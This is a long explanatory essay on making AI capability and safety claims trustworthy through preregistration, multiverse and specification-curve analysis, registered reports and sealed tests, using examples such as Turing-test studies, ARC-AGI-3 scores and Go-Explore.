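In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if people chatting with it by text can't tell that it isn't human. Researchers have to decide what "can't tell" means.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online Turing test. Their best GPT-4 prompt passed in 49.7% of games, while human participants passed in 66%. That is a near miss if the threshold is 50% and a clear failure if it is the human rate. Because this prompt was the best of several, some of its score may be luck.

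Their preregistered 2025 study used a more demanding design. Each judge chatted with a hidden person and a hidden machine at the same time and had to pick the person, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. A machine that judges can't distinguish from a person should be picked half the time, so the design sets the threshold at 50%.

UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had a prompt telling them to adopt a particular persona, and their performance dropped sharply without it.

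The registered plan makes it much less likely that Jones and Bergen tried many tests and published the one that GPT-4.5 passed. Because they tested the models with and without the persona, readers can also see that the result depended on the prompt as well as the model. The plan does not settle whether a model told to adopt a persona should count as passing. It also cannot stop a headline such as "GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test" from leaving out the persona.

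### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. A psychologist has to recruit participants before seeing any data, but anyone can run a released language model within seconds, look at the answers, and then register a plan that predicts them.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this for researchers who use language models to label data:

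1. Develop the prompts and settings on current models.
2. Register them, along with a precise rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on it and report the result.

They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so none should have been labelled AI-written. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. They should pick the second day about half the time. A "hack" was any set-up that produced a false effect, meaning the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

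Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 14 models, then registered their protocol on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and five more followed by the end of May. Of the seven hacks that had worked on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration, only one worked on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models, 6 of 23 hacks on the review task and 12 of 44 on the diary task still worked on the next model, so the protocol would have stopped nearly three quarters of them.

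The study itself departed slightly from its plan by including GPT 5.4, which was not on the registered list of earlier models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this and say that it does not affect the confirmatory analysis, but all seven hacks in their headline result come from GPT 5.4. The conclusion is the same if one starts instead from GPT 5.3 Chat, the last model on the list. Their tables show that it had five hacks, none of which worked on Grok 4.20.

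Many of the hacks were also tiny. On the diary task, a result had to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only 2 of the 44 hacks did. About 24% of all results on that task counted as hacks, so a carry-over rate of 27% is close to the rate expected if success on one model did not predict success on the next.

That is still a big improvement for the reader. Four of the six later models had at least one configuration that produced a false effect. A researcher free to search would have found it, but one who had to commit beforehand usually would not have. Waiting for the next model would have taken a median of about ten days. The protocol also did not hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built real differences into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test of the same model did.

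Researchers can't apply this method directly to a milestone claim, because the claim is about one particular model and testing the next model would test a different claim. But a developer can reverse the order by freezing the model first and then testing it on tasks written afterward. Kaggle's Konwinski Prize did this with software problems.

### Locked criteria in invented worlds

Zhang (2026) kept the plan fixed more strictly in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. The test measures whether models can work out the laws of an unfamiliar world. In one world, a steady push produces a steady speed instead of acceleration (*F* = *mv* instead of *F* = *ma*). The model reads 12 everyday observations, proposes rules that explain them, restates the rules in a usable form, predicts what will happen in new situations, and then reviews its own work.

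Before collecting any data for a world, Zhang put the prompts, predictions, pass criteria and scoring scripts in one file and computed its hash, a short code that changes if any character in the file changes. Software then checked the hash whenever anyone changed the project. If Zhang found a flaw in the criteria, he or she had to create a new version with its own hash and keep the old one. Two language models graded every answer, and if they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers for a world, a person reviewed the disagreements.

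Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world. Together they passed 6 of 15 attempts in the *F* = *mv* world, 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a world where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second.

The locked plan shows when Zhang chose the criteria, but other criteria would have produced a different winner. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five *F* = *mv* attempts, and on content alone it would have led Claude by 5 to 3. The plan also required the set of rules to be well organised, and GPT-5.5 failed that requirement three times, so it passed 2 of 5 to Claude's 3 of 5. Readers can be fairly confident that Zhang did not add the organisation requirement to demote GPT-5.5, but another researcher could have locked a plan without it.

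A hash shows that a file has not changed, but someone still has to confirm the file's date, so an outside registry is better evidence than a researcher's own files.

### A template for AI experiments

Vaccaro makes the general case for preregistering experiments on how AI agents behave, such as whether they bargain fairly or share human biases. These experiments are risky because they leave many choices open, as psychology experiments do, and because another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies instead of requiring weeks of recruiting.

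Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could truthfully report "consistent" anchoring in three models from different families by choosing the right versions.

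Vaccaro's template asks researchers to register:

- the exact model version, settings, limits on length and retries, and the full text of every prompt;
- how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and whether those results shaped the hypothesis;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it;
- how they will treat refusals and unreadable answers;
- every model and prompt they will use to check robustness, with a promise to report all of them;
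- any later decisions that depend on early results, written as rules ("if accuracy is below 20%, we will…").

The history of pilot tests is the most useful addition to a preregistration. Without it, a researcher can try many set-ups, find one that works, and register only that one. A dishonest researcher could still hide the search, but only by making a specific false statement rather than by saying nothing.

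Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt there is much point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make unreported searches more likely. Others would rather rely on published code, since anyone can rerun an AI experiment, but rerunning the published version reproduces the result without revealing the versions that failed.

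Vaccaro sees less need for preregistration on ordinary benchmarks because fixed questions and scoring rules limit the researcher's choices, but this underrates the choices that remain. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, even though the games and scoring formula are fixed.

Capability claims also differ from claims about behaviour in how to interpret results that vary with the prompt. If a model shows anchoring under one prompt and not under another, neither result is the "real" one. With a capability, success is more informative than failure, so a developer can legitimately search for the prompt that works best. Only the test that comes after the search needs to be registered.

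*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting framework for AI tests that includes preregistration at two stages. Before building a new test, developers should register what it will measure and how they will select its tasks. Whoever runs the test should then register the methods, thresholds and decision rules, the score they expect, and the comparisons they will report. Afterwards they should list every departure from what they registered, with a time stamp and a reason.

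The online platform that displays the cards does not collect these commitments. It draws on published material and leaves plans to separate registries, so even a complete card may not show whether a score came from a planned test. Its authors had good reason to limit what they asked for, because in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric they examined, reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score.

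In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They ask developers to state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they preregistered it. A developer may want a low score on these tests, so the plan should commit it to a minimum amount of elicitation. Otherwise the developer could "pass" by making too little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

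### When one success is enough without a plan

Some milestones seem to need no plan. If the claim is that a machine has done something, and it has, a long search beforehand does not make the claim false, just as earlier failed expeditions do not invalidate the first ascent of a mountain.

Some claims don't need preregistration because the result can be checked directly. Zhang mentions that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and that nine outside mathematicians helped verify it. The number of attempts it took to find the counterexample doesn't affect whether it is valid.

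Test scores are different because people care about them mainly as a sign of how a system would do on other questions. A program that answers at random would pass a 20-question exam with four options per question and a 60% pass mark about once in 1,070 attempts. Someone who runs it 5,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing at least one pass, and can then truthfully make the existence claim that a program has passed the exam, even though the program would do no better than chance on other questions.

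The two cases differ in how easily the search could succeed by accident. A false counterexample has practically no chance of surviving a reliable check, whereas the guessing program needs only a few thousand tries to succeed by chance. A developer who wants credit for a single success therefore has to disclose the number of tries, unless no realistic search could succeed by accident.

By this standard, Astra's results are solid evidence that the model can solve ARC-AGI-3 games with the Provider Adapter. A system that couldn't play the games would have no realistic chance of scoring 96.7%, the lowest of Astra's six scores.

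An existence claim also covers only what happened. The lists of moves from Go-Explore's first phase proved that solutions exist in the deterministic version of Montezuma's Revenge, but not that the algorithm had produced an agent that could play the game.

A confirmatory run can test claims that go beyond a single success. The developer can first search over prompts, harnesses and seeds for as long as it likes. It then freezes the best set-up, publishes the plan, and runs that set-up on tasks not used in the search, so the size of the search no longer inflates the score.

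Even with preregistration, luck can affect whether a system passes the final run, especially when the test is small. Suppose the fresh set has 55 tasks that a system either solves or doesn't, and the threshold is 75%, so the system must solve at least 42 to pass. A system that solves 70% of such tasks in the long run has about a 19% chance of passing, and one that solves 80% has about a 20% chance of failing. With 220 tasks, those risks fall to about 6% and 3%.

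Some feats, such as solving an open problem, can't be repeated on fresh tasks, because the problem is no longer open once someone has solved it. The claim that the same system could solve other open problems is separate, and testing it requires new problems.

### A plan for an ARC-AGI-3 claim

The plan below is for a claim like the disputed one about Astra. The model and the numbers are invented.

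| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the harness named below, Model X can learn unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games about as efficiently as people who finish them. |
| Earlier tests | The developer lists every set-up it tried on the 25 public games, with the scores. |
| Model version | One exact version, frozen on the day of registration. The tester stops if the service switches to another. |
| Harness | A named version of the Provider Adapter, with retained reasoning and compaction on. No code tools and no instructions written for these games. |
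| Effort | High. |
| Task set | 55 new games that an outside tester finishes after registration and keeps from the developer until the test. |
| Human baseline | The median number of actions among people who complete each level, fixed before the model plays. |
| Number of runs | Three runs of all 55 games, all reported. |
| Threshold | An average score of at least 90% over the three runs. Anything lower is a miss. |
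| Exclusions | None for refusals, time-outs or model errors. Unfinished levels score zero. If the game software crashes, the tester restarts that game once with the same settings. After a second crash, the game drops out of all three runs. |
| Stopping rule | A game ends when the model finishes it or uses five times the baseline number of actions on one level. The test ends after the third run, whatever the scores. |
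| Publication | The tester publishes the result and any departures from the plan within 30 days. |

Naming one effort setting prevents the developer from trying several and reporting the best. The limit on actions barely lowers the model's score, since a level completed in five times the baseline number of actions earns only 4%. At Astra's price of about $18,800 a run, three runs would cost roughly $56,000.

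The outside tester matters more than any single line of the table. A developer that held the games itself could run the test privately, register the plan after a good result, and discard it after a bad one. It could also register several plans and publicise only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-identical plans and that OSF makes registrations public after a delay, but a company could still spread its plans over several sites. The extra plans would help it little if an outside tester held the only copy of the games and published every result.

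The plan could include a run on the standard harness as a secondary result. This would show readers how much the score depends on the adapter, but a good score on that run could not establish the milestone if the primary run had missed it.

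## Multiverse analysis: reporting every reasonable result

A preregistered plan commits a developer to one set of choices. If the plan names the Provider Adapter and high effort, readers learn whether the model passed under those conditions, but not whether it would have passed with another harness or effort level. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results.

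Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They point out that an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary even if a researcher makes it before seeing the data. Preregistration prevents researchers from picking the option that gives the best result, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on the option they registered.

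### One study, 120 analyses

They demonstrated the method on the menstrual-cycle study that compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious on fertile days, while women in relationships were more religious. In their first sample, of 275 women, the p-value was .012. Steegen and colleagues reanalysed the data in four steps:

1. List the choices that lie between the raw data and the result. They found five: which days count as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next period, who counts as single, whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates.
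2. Keep the defensible options for each choice. Where possible, they took the alternatives from the same research group's other papers, which supplied four more definitions of fertile days.
3. Combine the options and remove combinations that contradict themselves. The options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent, for example because they used a woman's own estimate of her cycle length in one step and a calculated length in another. That left 120.
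4. Run the same analysis on all of them and show every result.

Only 7 of the 120 analyses gave a significant result. If there were no effect at all, the expected number would be 6.

Results were less clear in the second sample, which had 502 women. The effect on religiosity was significant in 88 of 210 analyses (42%). The effect on social attitudes was significant in 49%, and nearly all of the disagreement between analyses came from one questionnaire item. The effect was almost always significant when the analysis counted women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, and never significant when it counted them as in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed the choice of how to classify these women and cut the first sample's combinations from 120 to 40.

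Steegen and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for how many analyses must be significant. If half are significant and nobody can say which options are better, they think the data do not settle the question.

### Specification curves and the joint test

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, the psychologists who coined "researcher degrees of freedom", developed a version of multiverse analysis that also tests all the specifications together. *Specification Curve* (2015), their working paper that became a journal article in 2020, sorts the results from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve. Marks below each point show which choices produced it.

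Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is the finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Critics had published four letters, each proposing a different way to analyse the data. Simonsohn and colleagues identified 1,728 reasonable specifications, in which the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Only 37 of the estimates were statistically significant.

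It is hard to tell whether 37 significant specifications is a lot, because all the specifications use the same storms, so their results tend to agree. To find out, the researchers shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which guarantees that names have nothing to do with deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications. They did this 500 times. In 425 of the shuffled data sets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the joint p-value is 425/500, or .85.

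Near-unanimous agreement among specifications can be weak evidence, because specifications that share data often agree even when there is no effect. In the real data, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates (99%) had feminine names causing more deaths, but the same test gives that agreement a p-value of .156.

By contrast, an experiment with fictitious job applications found a real effect. Applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls from employers, and this result was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, with a joint p-value below .002.

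Researchers also choose how to summarise the curve. Simonsohn and colleagues used three measures: the median effect, the share of estimates with the same sign and the share that were also significant. R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to a software package, replaces the second measure with a statistic that combines the p-values of all specifications.

AI researchers could use the joint test to compare two models by randomly swapping the models' answers to each question. The test doesn't apply to a claim that one model has passed a fixed threshold, because there is no second model to swap answers with.

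### Many analysts instead of many analyses

In a many-analyst study, independent teams get the same data and the same question, and each team chooses its own analysis. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams expressed their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest.

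The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Neither the teams' statistical expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their methods explained the differences. Nobody had an obvious reason to want a particular answer, so ordinary judgement seems enough to produce a spread like this.

The teams disagreed less than the range suggests. Two teams reported 2.88 and 2.93, both with very wide margins of error, and the other 27 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.71. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

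A many-analyst study shows which choices experts make, and popular choices count for more because more teams make them. But the teams differ in many ways at once (these 29 used 21 different sets of control variables), so it is hard to tell which choice caused a difference in results. A multiverse analysis makes this easier by varying the choices systematically, but it can only include options that its authors thought of.

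AI agents have made many-analyst studies much cheaper. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 Claude Code agents that independently tested six hypotheses about trading in a large stock-market fund. Their results differed, but substantially less after the agents read the five top-rated reports. That convergence doesn't show that the reports were right.

Agents can also reveal options that a fixed list leaves out. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which about a third of 1,120 recorded items did not fit the researchers' list of analysis choices. In one example, a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion. The spread of results also depended on which model did the analysis and what persona it had, so someone who wanted a particular answer could pursue it by choosing the model or persona instead of the analysis.

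### Eighteen verdicts on Go-Explore

Go-Explore's results on Montezuma's Revenge form a small multiverse. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues published six averages, for networks with and without hand-coded information under three combinations of training and test conditions. Comparing each average with three human scores (an average player's 4,753, the experts' 34,900 and the world record of 1,219,200) gives 18 comparisons for judging whether Go-Explore is better than people.

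| Go-Explore's average | Above the average player? | Above experts? | Above the world record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without hand-coded information** | | | |
| Trained and tested with no-ops: 35,410 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same networks, sticky actions in the test: 19,540 | Yes | No | No |
| Sticky actions in second phase and test: 33,836 | Yes | No | No |
| **With hand-coded information** | | | |
| Trained and tested with no-ops: 469,209 | Yes | Yes | No |
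| Same networks, sticky actions in the test: 72,543 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sticky actions in second phase and test: 281,264 | Yes | Yes | No |

Ten of the 18 verdicts are "above human". The choice of human score matters most, since Go-Explore beats the average player in all six cases, experts in four and the record in none. The choice of test changes the verdict only when Go-Explore without hand-coded information is compared with experts. It beats them by 510 points with no-ops but loses to them with sticky actions.

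This last point assumes that 19,540 is the score without hand-coded information. The 2018 announcement assigns 19,540 and 72,543 the other way round, which is almost certainly a mistake, because it would mean that sticky actions doubled the weaker networks' score. The total of ten is the same either way.

Lehman and colleagues used the highest score instead of the average when they claimed to beat the world record. Doing the same here would change at least one "No" in the last column to a "Yes".

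"Ten out of 18" is a poor summary because it depends on which human scores are in the table. Go-Explore would exceed the human score in 10 of 12 cases without the world record, and in 4 of 12 without the average player. The three columns measure different things, so it is better to report them separately.

### Multiverses in machine learning

Nießl and colleagues applied multiverse analysis to a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, which used 18 data sets. They varied which data sets to include (all 18 or one of eight subgroups), which of two accuracy measures to use, and which of four ways to fill in a score when a method crashed. These choices give 72 combinations, before any decision about how to combine the scores into a ranking.

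Their discussion of crashes is especially relevant to AI tests. A tester can give a crashed run the score of random guessing, which penalises unreliable methods, or the average of the runs that worked, which largely excuses them. Nießl and colleagues knew of no guidance on this choice, and they say many benchmark studies don't report it.

In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) used a multiverse analysis to examine a dispute about two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. One group had reported that SGD with momentum, an older optimiser, beat the popular Adam. Others found that this advantage disappeared when they tuned Adam's epsilon, a setting most people leave at its default.

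Bell and colleagues varied epsilon and the learning rate together on one image-recognition task. SGD performed better than Adam over a wide middle range of learning rates, while Adam performed better at low rates and perhaps at very high ones. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the performance difference, and epsilon almost none. Researchers on both sides had reported results that were true for the settings they tried but did not show how the two optimisers compare in general.

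The largest recent example is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three harnesses, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. Its preregistered plan listed 29 analysis choices, which would allow about 537 million (2²⁹) specifications if each choice had only two options. Gringras planned to run 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but instead ran a main curve of 18, which varied three choices, and an exploratory curve of 384, which varied nine. The paper discloses this change.

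The map-reduce harness splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points, and the effect was significant in all 18 specifications of the main curve.

Another harness has a second copy of the model criticise the first one's answer. In the main analysis, this harness lowered the score by 0.8 points, too little to matter by the preregistered standard. But 74.2% of the specifications in the exploratory curve showed a significant improvement. A paper that reported just one specification could have claimed either a negligible effect or a significant improvement.

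Gringras also mentions a study by Simson and colleagues, who used a specification curve to show that design choices substantially change how fair a machine-learning system appears.

Specifications can all agree and still be wrong in the same way. The map-reduce harness usually removed the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the model was working on parts of a different question. Gringras compared it with another map-reduce harness that let the model see the original question at every step. On the same 50 questions with the same model, the score fell by 28 points with the first harness and by 4 with the second. All 18 specifications reanalysed answers from the first harness, so none could have revealed the problem.

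### Options that are not equally good

In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021), Del Giudice and Gangestad object that researchers often combine options that are not interchangeable. Including an option that is worse than the others, or that answers a different question, changes the spread of results without showing how uncertain the finding is. A sound finding can then look fragile because half of the analyses were bad.

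The method's inventors partly agree. Steegen and colleagues write that varying a choice is uninformative when only one option is clearly appropriate, but they want to include every plausible option, not just the most plausible ones. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude specifications that a researcher considers invalid. They also exclude near-duplicates, which would count one option several times. They accept that experts will disagree about which specifications are valid.

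GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much this can matter. ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort levels with two harnesses, which makes 12 scores:

| Scores included | Lowest | Median | Highest | Scores of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 17.5% | 46.7% | 62.7% | 0 of 6 |
| Provider Adapter | 96.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 6 of 6 |
| Both | 17.5% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 6 of 12 |

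The combined median of 79.7% doesn't represent either of the two groups of results, because it is halfway between them and 17 points from the nearest score Astra got.

The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's products keep, so it is a bad option for testing a claim about what customers can get. Including it would lower the median without revealing anything about the product. The adapter is the unsuitable option if the claim is about how well Astra works from its own written notes.

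Removing options is also an easy way to cheat, since a developer can call any harness with a low score defective. The reason for removing one should make sense to someone who hasn't seen the scores. For example, a developer could remove a harness because it discards information that the product keeps, but not because it underestimates the model. Preregistering the list of options, as Simonsohn and colleagues suggest for specification curves, is safer still. When experts disagree, as ARC Prize and OpenAI did about the two harnesses, a report can show each group of results separately.

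### Which number to report

For a claim that a system *can* do something, the highest result is what matters, because one success is enough. Bell and colleagues make this point about the optimiser dispute, where one setting in which Adam won refuted the claim that SGD always wins. A confirmatory run can then check that the highest score was not just luck.

For a claim that a system does something *reliably*, the median score over reasonable set-ups and the share of set-ups that reach the threshold are better measures than the best score. With the adapter, Astra's median of 98.4% is almost as high as its best score, so it makes little difference which one OpenAI reports. Repeated runs are still needed to check whether the same set-up gives the same result twice, because the median doesn't show this.

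Safety claims should also report the lowest result. Gringras measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 resisted agreeing with a user's opinion just to please them. It resisted in 47% to 50% of cases when tested directly or with two of the harnesses, but in only 32% with map-reduce. The median of 48% would overstate the model's resistance for a company that uses map-reduce.

The right way to compare systems depends on what users can adjust. SGD beat Adam at most of the learning rates that Bell and colleagues tried, which matters to someone who can't change the rate. They also concluded that the choice of optimiser may make little difference if the learning rate is suitable. Someone who can tune the rate should therefore compare the optimisers with each at its best learning rate.

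### The cost of running everything

The 120 analyses of the menstrual-cycle data used the same answers from the same women, so each extra analysis took almost no work. Similarly, once an AI tester has saved a model's answers, trying another scoring rule or another way of counting crashes takes only a little computing time. But a different prompt, harness or effort level requires running the model again.

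Astra's 12 scores on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $358,500 in total. Trying three prompts and running each combination three times would take 108 runs and cost about $3.2 million.

Varying one choice at a time takes fewer runs, but it doesn't show how the choices affect each other. A tester who varied the effort level only with the adapter would conclude that effort hardly affects Astra's score, and would miss its larger effect on the standard harness.

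Random sampling is a better way to save money. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend it for sets of specifications that are too large to run in full. If a tester picked 20 of the 108 runs at random, the estimated share of runs above a threshold would have a standard error of at most about 10 percentage points, and the runs would cost around $600,000. The tester could also do all 108 runs with only 5 of the 55 games, chosen at random for each run. That would cost about $293,000 if the games cost about the same, and it would give a good estimate of the overall effect of each choice, though the score of any single run would be very noisy.

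A tester can also use earlier results to choose which settings to run next. Bell and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the results of untested settings and how uncertain each prediction is. They then repeatedly tested the settings that would reduce the total uncertainty most, whereas ordinary tuning searches for the highest score. They tried both approaches on a small program for classifying tumours, and the best scores were similar. Tuning made it look as if only one small region of settings worked well, but their method showed that this region was part of a long plateau of similar scores.

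This approach works best for numerical settings, where similar values usually give similar results. It is less useful for harnesses, because two that look alike can differ in one crucial detail, such as whether they keep the model's reasoning.

A random sample of runs gives a good estimate of the median score but can easily miss the highest one. A random 20 of the 108 runs would include the highest-scoring run only 19% of the time, so a developer who wants to show what a model can do still has to search for the best set-up.

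## Registered reports: review before the result

A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts in principle based on its plan, before the data exist. Unlike preregistration or a multiverse analysis alone, this gives reviewers a say in the plan and keeps the journal from rejecting the paper because the result is dull.

### Two rounds of review

*Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports* (Syed and Frankenhuis, 2025) describes two stages of review. At stage 1, the researchers send the journal their introduction, method and planned analysis. Reviewers judge whether the question and the design are good enough, and can ask for changes. Once they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. The researchers then run the study, add the results and resubmit the paper. At stage 2, the reviewers check that the researchers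 followed the plan competently and gave good reasons for any departures. They can't demand a different design or reject the paper because the results don't support the hypothesis.

Preregistration also fixes the plan, but nobody has to review it first, and the researchers still need a result that a journal will want. With a registered report, a journal has already agreed to publish the study, so the researchers gain much less from a positive result. Reviewers can also catch mistakes while they are easy to fix. In the case of the team that raised its length limit after its model scored 73% on an exam, a stage 1 reviewer might have noticed before the first run that the limit was too low. That would have avoided the argument over whether the later score of 76% counted.

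### 44% against 96%

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The ordinary papers reported support for 96% of these hypotheses, and the registered reports for 44%.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Let *t* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and *w* the power of the studies, meaning the chance that a study detects a real effect. At the usual 5% significance level,

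share of positive results = *t* · *w* + (1 − *t*) · 0.05.

At 80% power, a common target, psychologists would get only 80% positive results even if every hypothesis they tested were true. To reach 96% honestly, nearly all their hypotheses would have to be true, and their studies would have to detect nearly every real effect. The 44% is much easier to believe, because at the same power it would mean that about half the hypotheses were true.

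The format may not explain the entire gap. Syed and Frankenhuis point out that researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, or that those who choose the format may be more diligent. The gap was about as large among replications as among original studies, so replications don't account for it.

The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers on 19 criteria. The registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19, with substantial differences for the rigour of the methods and analysis but slight ones for novelty. Studies weren't assigned to the format at random, so the ratings may be higher because better researchers chose it. The Center promotes registered reports, but its own researchers stressed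 this limitation.

### Review without a journal

Parapsychology, the study of psychic powers, is a good field for testing the effect of registered reports because, if there are no such powers, only about 5% of hypotheses should find support, by chance. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report that one parapsychology journal ran an early version of registered reports from 1976 to 1992. The data supported 8.4% of the hypotheses in those papers, compared with 28.4% in the journal's other papers.

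Wiseman and Watt then examined a registry at Edinburgh University that reviews plans but doesn't promise publication in a journal. Its staff have asked for revisions to almost every plan, and researchers can't withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Studies registered there supported 16% of their hypotheses, compared with 46.6% for unregistered studies from the same journals. Ordinary psychology registries, which barely check submissions, showed no such drop in the one comparison limited to them.

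This suggests, but doesn't establish, that critical readers and a permanent public record may provide much of the benefit even without a journal's promise to publish. Watt helped set up the registry, the studies could differ in other ways, and 13 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had stopped early or not yet reported. The 16% is also still three times what chance would produce.

### What a journal can offer an AI company

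Computer scientists have tried the format. In 2020 and 2021, workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed proposals for experiments before researchers ran them. In software engineering, the Mining Software Repositories conference and a journal began jointly accepting registered reports in 2020. But the researchers in both fields were academics, who need publications.

An AI company can publish whatever it likes on its own website, so it gains little from a journal's promise to publish a study regardless of the result. Accepting the promise would also mean giving up the option of keeping quiet about a failure, and reviewers cannot make the company accept.

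Registered reports are also slow compared with model releases. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 was news in July 2026, and by September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. If a journal had spent three months reviewing a plan to test Sol, it would have approved the plan around the time most people lost interest in the model.

A plan doesn't have to name the model, though. Reviewers could approve the tasks, scoring and threshold once, and an outside tester could then run each new model under the same plan. Sculley and colleagues want something similar for AI evaluation in general, with repeatable procedures instead of fixed question sets. Nobody seems to do exactly this for milestone claims, but some existing tests are fairly close.

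### Sealed tests

In a sealed test, an outside body keeps the questions secret and runs the systems itself. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of face recognition, where the US standards institute, NIST, runs every vendor's software on the same hidden data and publishes detailed results. A vendor that does badly can't suppress its score, which is the protection from registered reports that matters most here.

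Unpublished benchmark questions don't get outside review. *FrontierMath*, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, shows how much that can matter. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in May 2026. Companies had been advertising their scores on it for some time. Access to the problems was also unequal. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems and solutions.

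Truong and colleagues would keep the questions secret but publish what the test is supposed to measure, the evidence that it does so, and how the scoring works. Outsiders could then review most of the plan, as reviewers do at stage 1, but they couldn't check the answer key for errors.

A sealed test also loses its secrecy with use. Testing a model through its developer's servers sends the developer the questions, and Sculley and colleagues would treat them as leaked from then on.

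### Competitions with hidden data

Competitions avoid this problem by using new tasks each time. The organisers fix the rules and the scoring before anyone enters, and they score every final entry on data that the competitors haven't seen. Like a registered report, a competition has a fixed plan and an outside check, but experts don't review the plan beforehand, and organisers make mistakes.

Sculley and colleagues acknowledge leaks in Kaggle's own contests. In one contest, entrants had to find signs of alien technology in radio telescope recordings, to which the organisers had added artificial signals. The software that created the signals used lower numerical precision than the real recordings. This minute difference was enough to tell the two apart, so a program could do well without learning anything about what a signal looks like. In another contest, a few teams found a research paper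 that described the hidden test data.

Thousands of competitors probably look harder for such flaws than two or three reviewers would, but they start only once the contest is under way, and they have a reason to exploit what they find.

Fresh tasks also have a drawback, because nobody can repeat last year's test on this year's model. Sculley and colleagues would accept this loss of exact reproducibility to avoid leaks. That is fine for ranking the entrants in one contest, but it makes it harder to say that AI has reached a milestone it failed to reach the year before.

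### First Proof

First Proof, a series of tests on research mathematics, is the closest thing AI has had to a registered report. Daniel Spielman, one of the mathematicians who started it, told Scientific American that most papers on using language models come from the companies that make them, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

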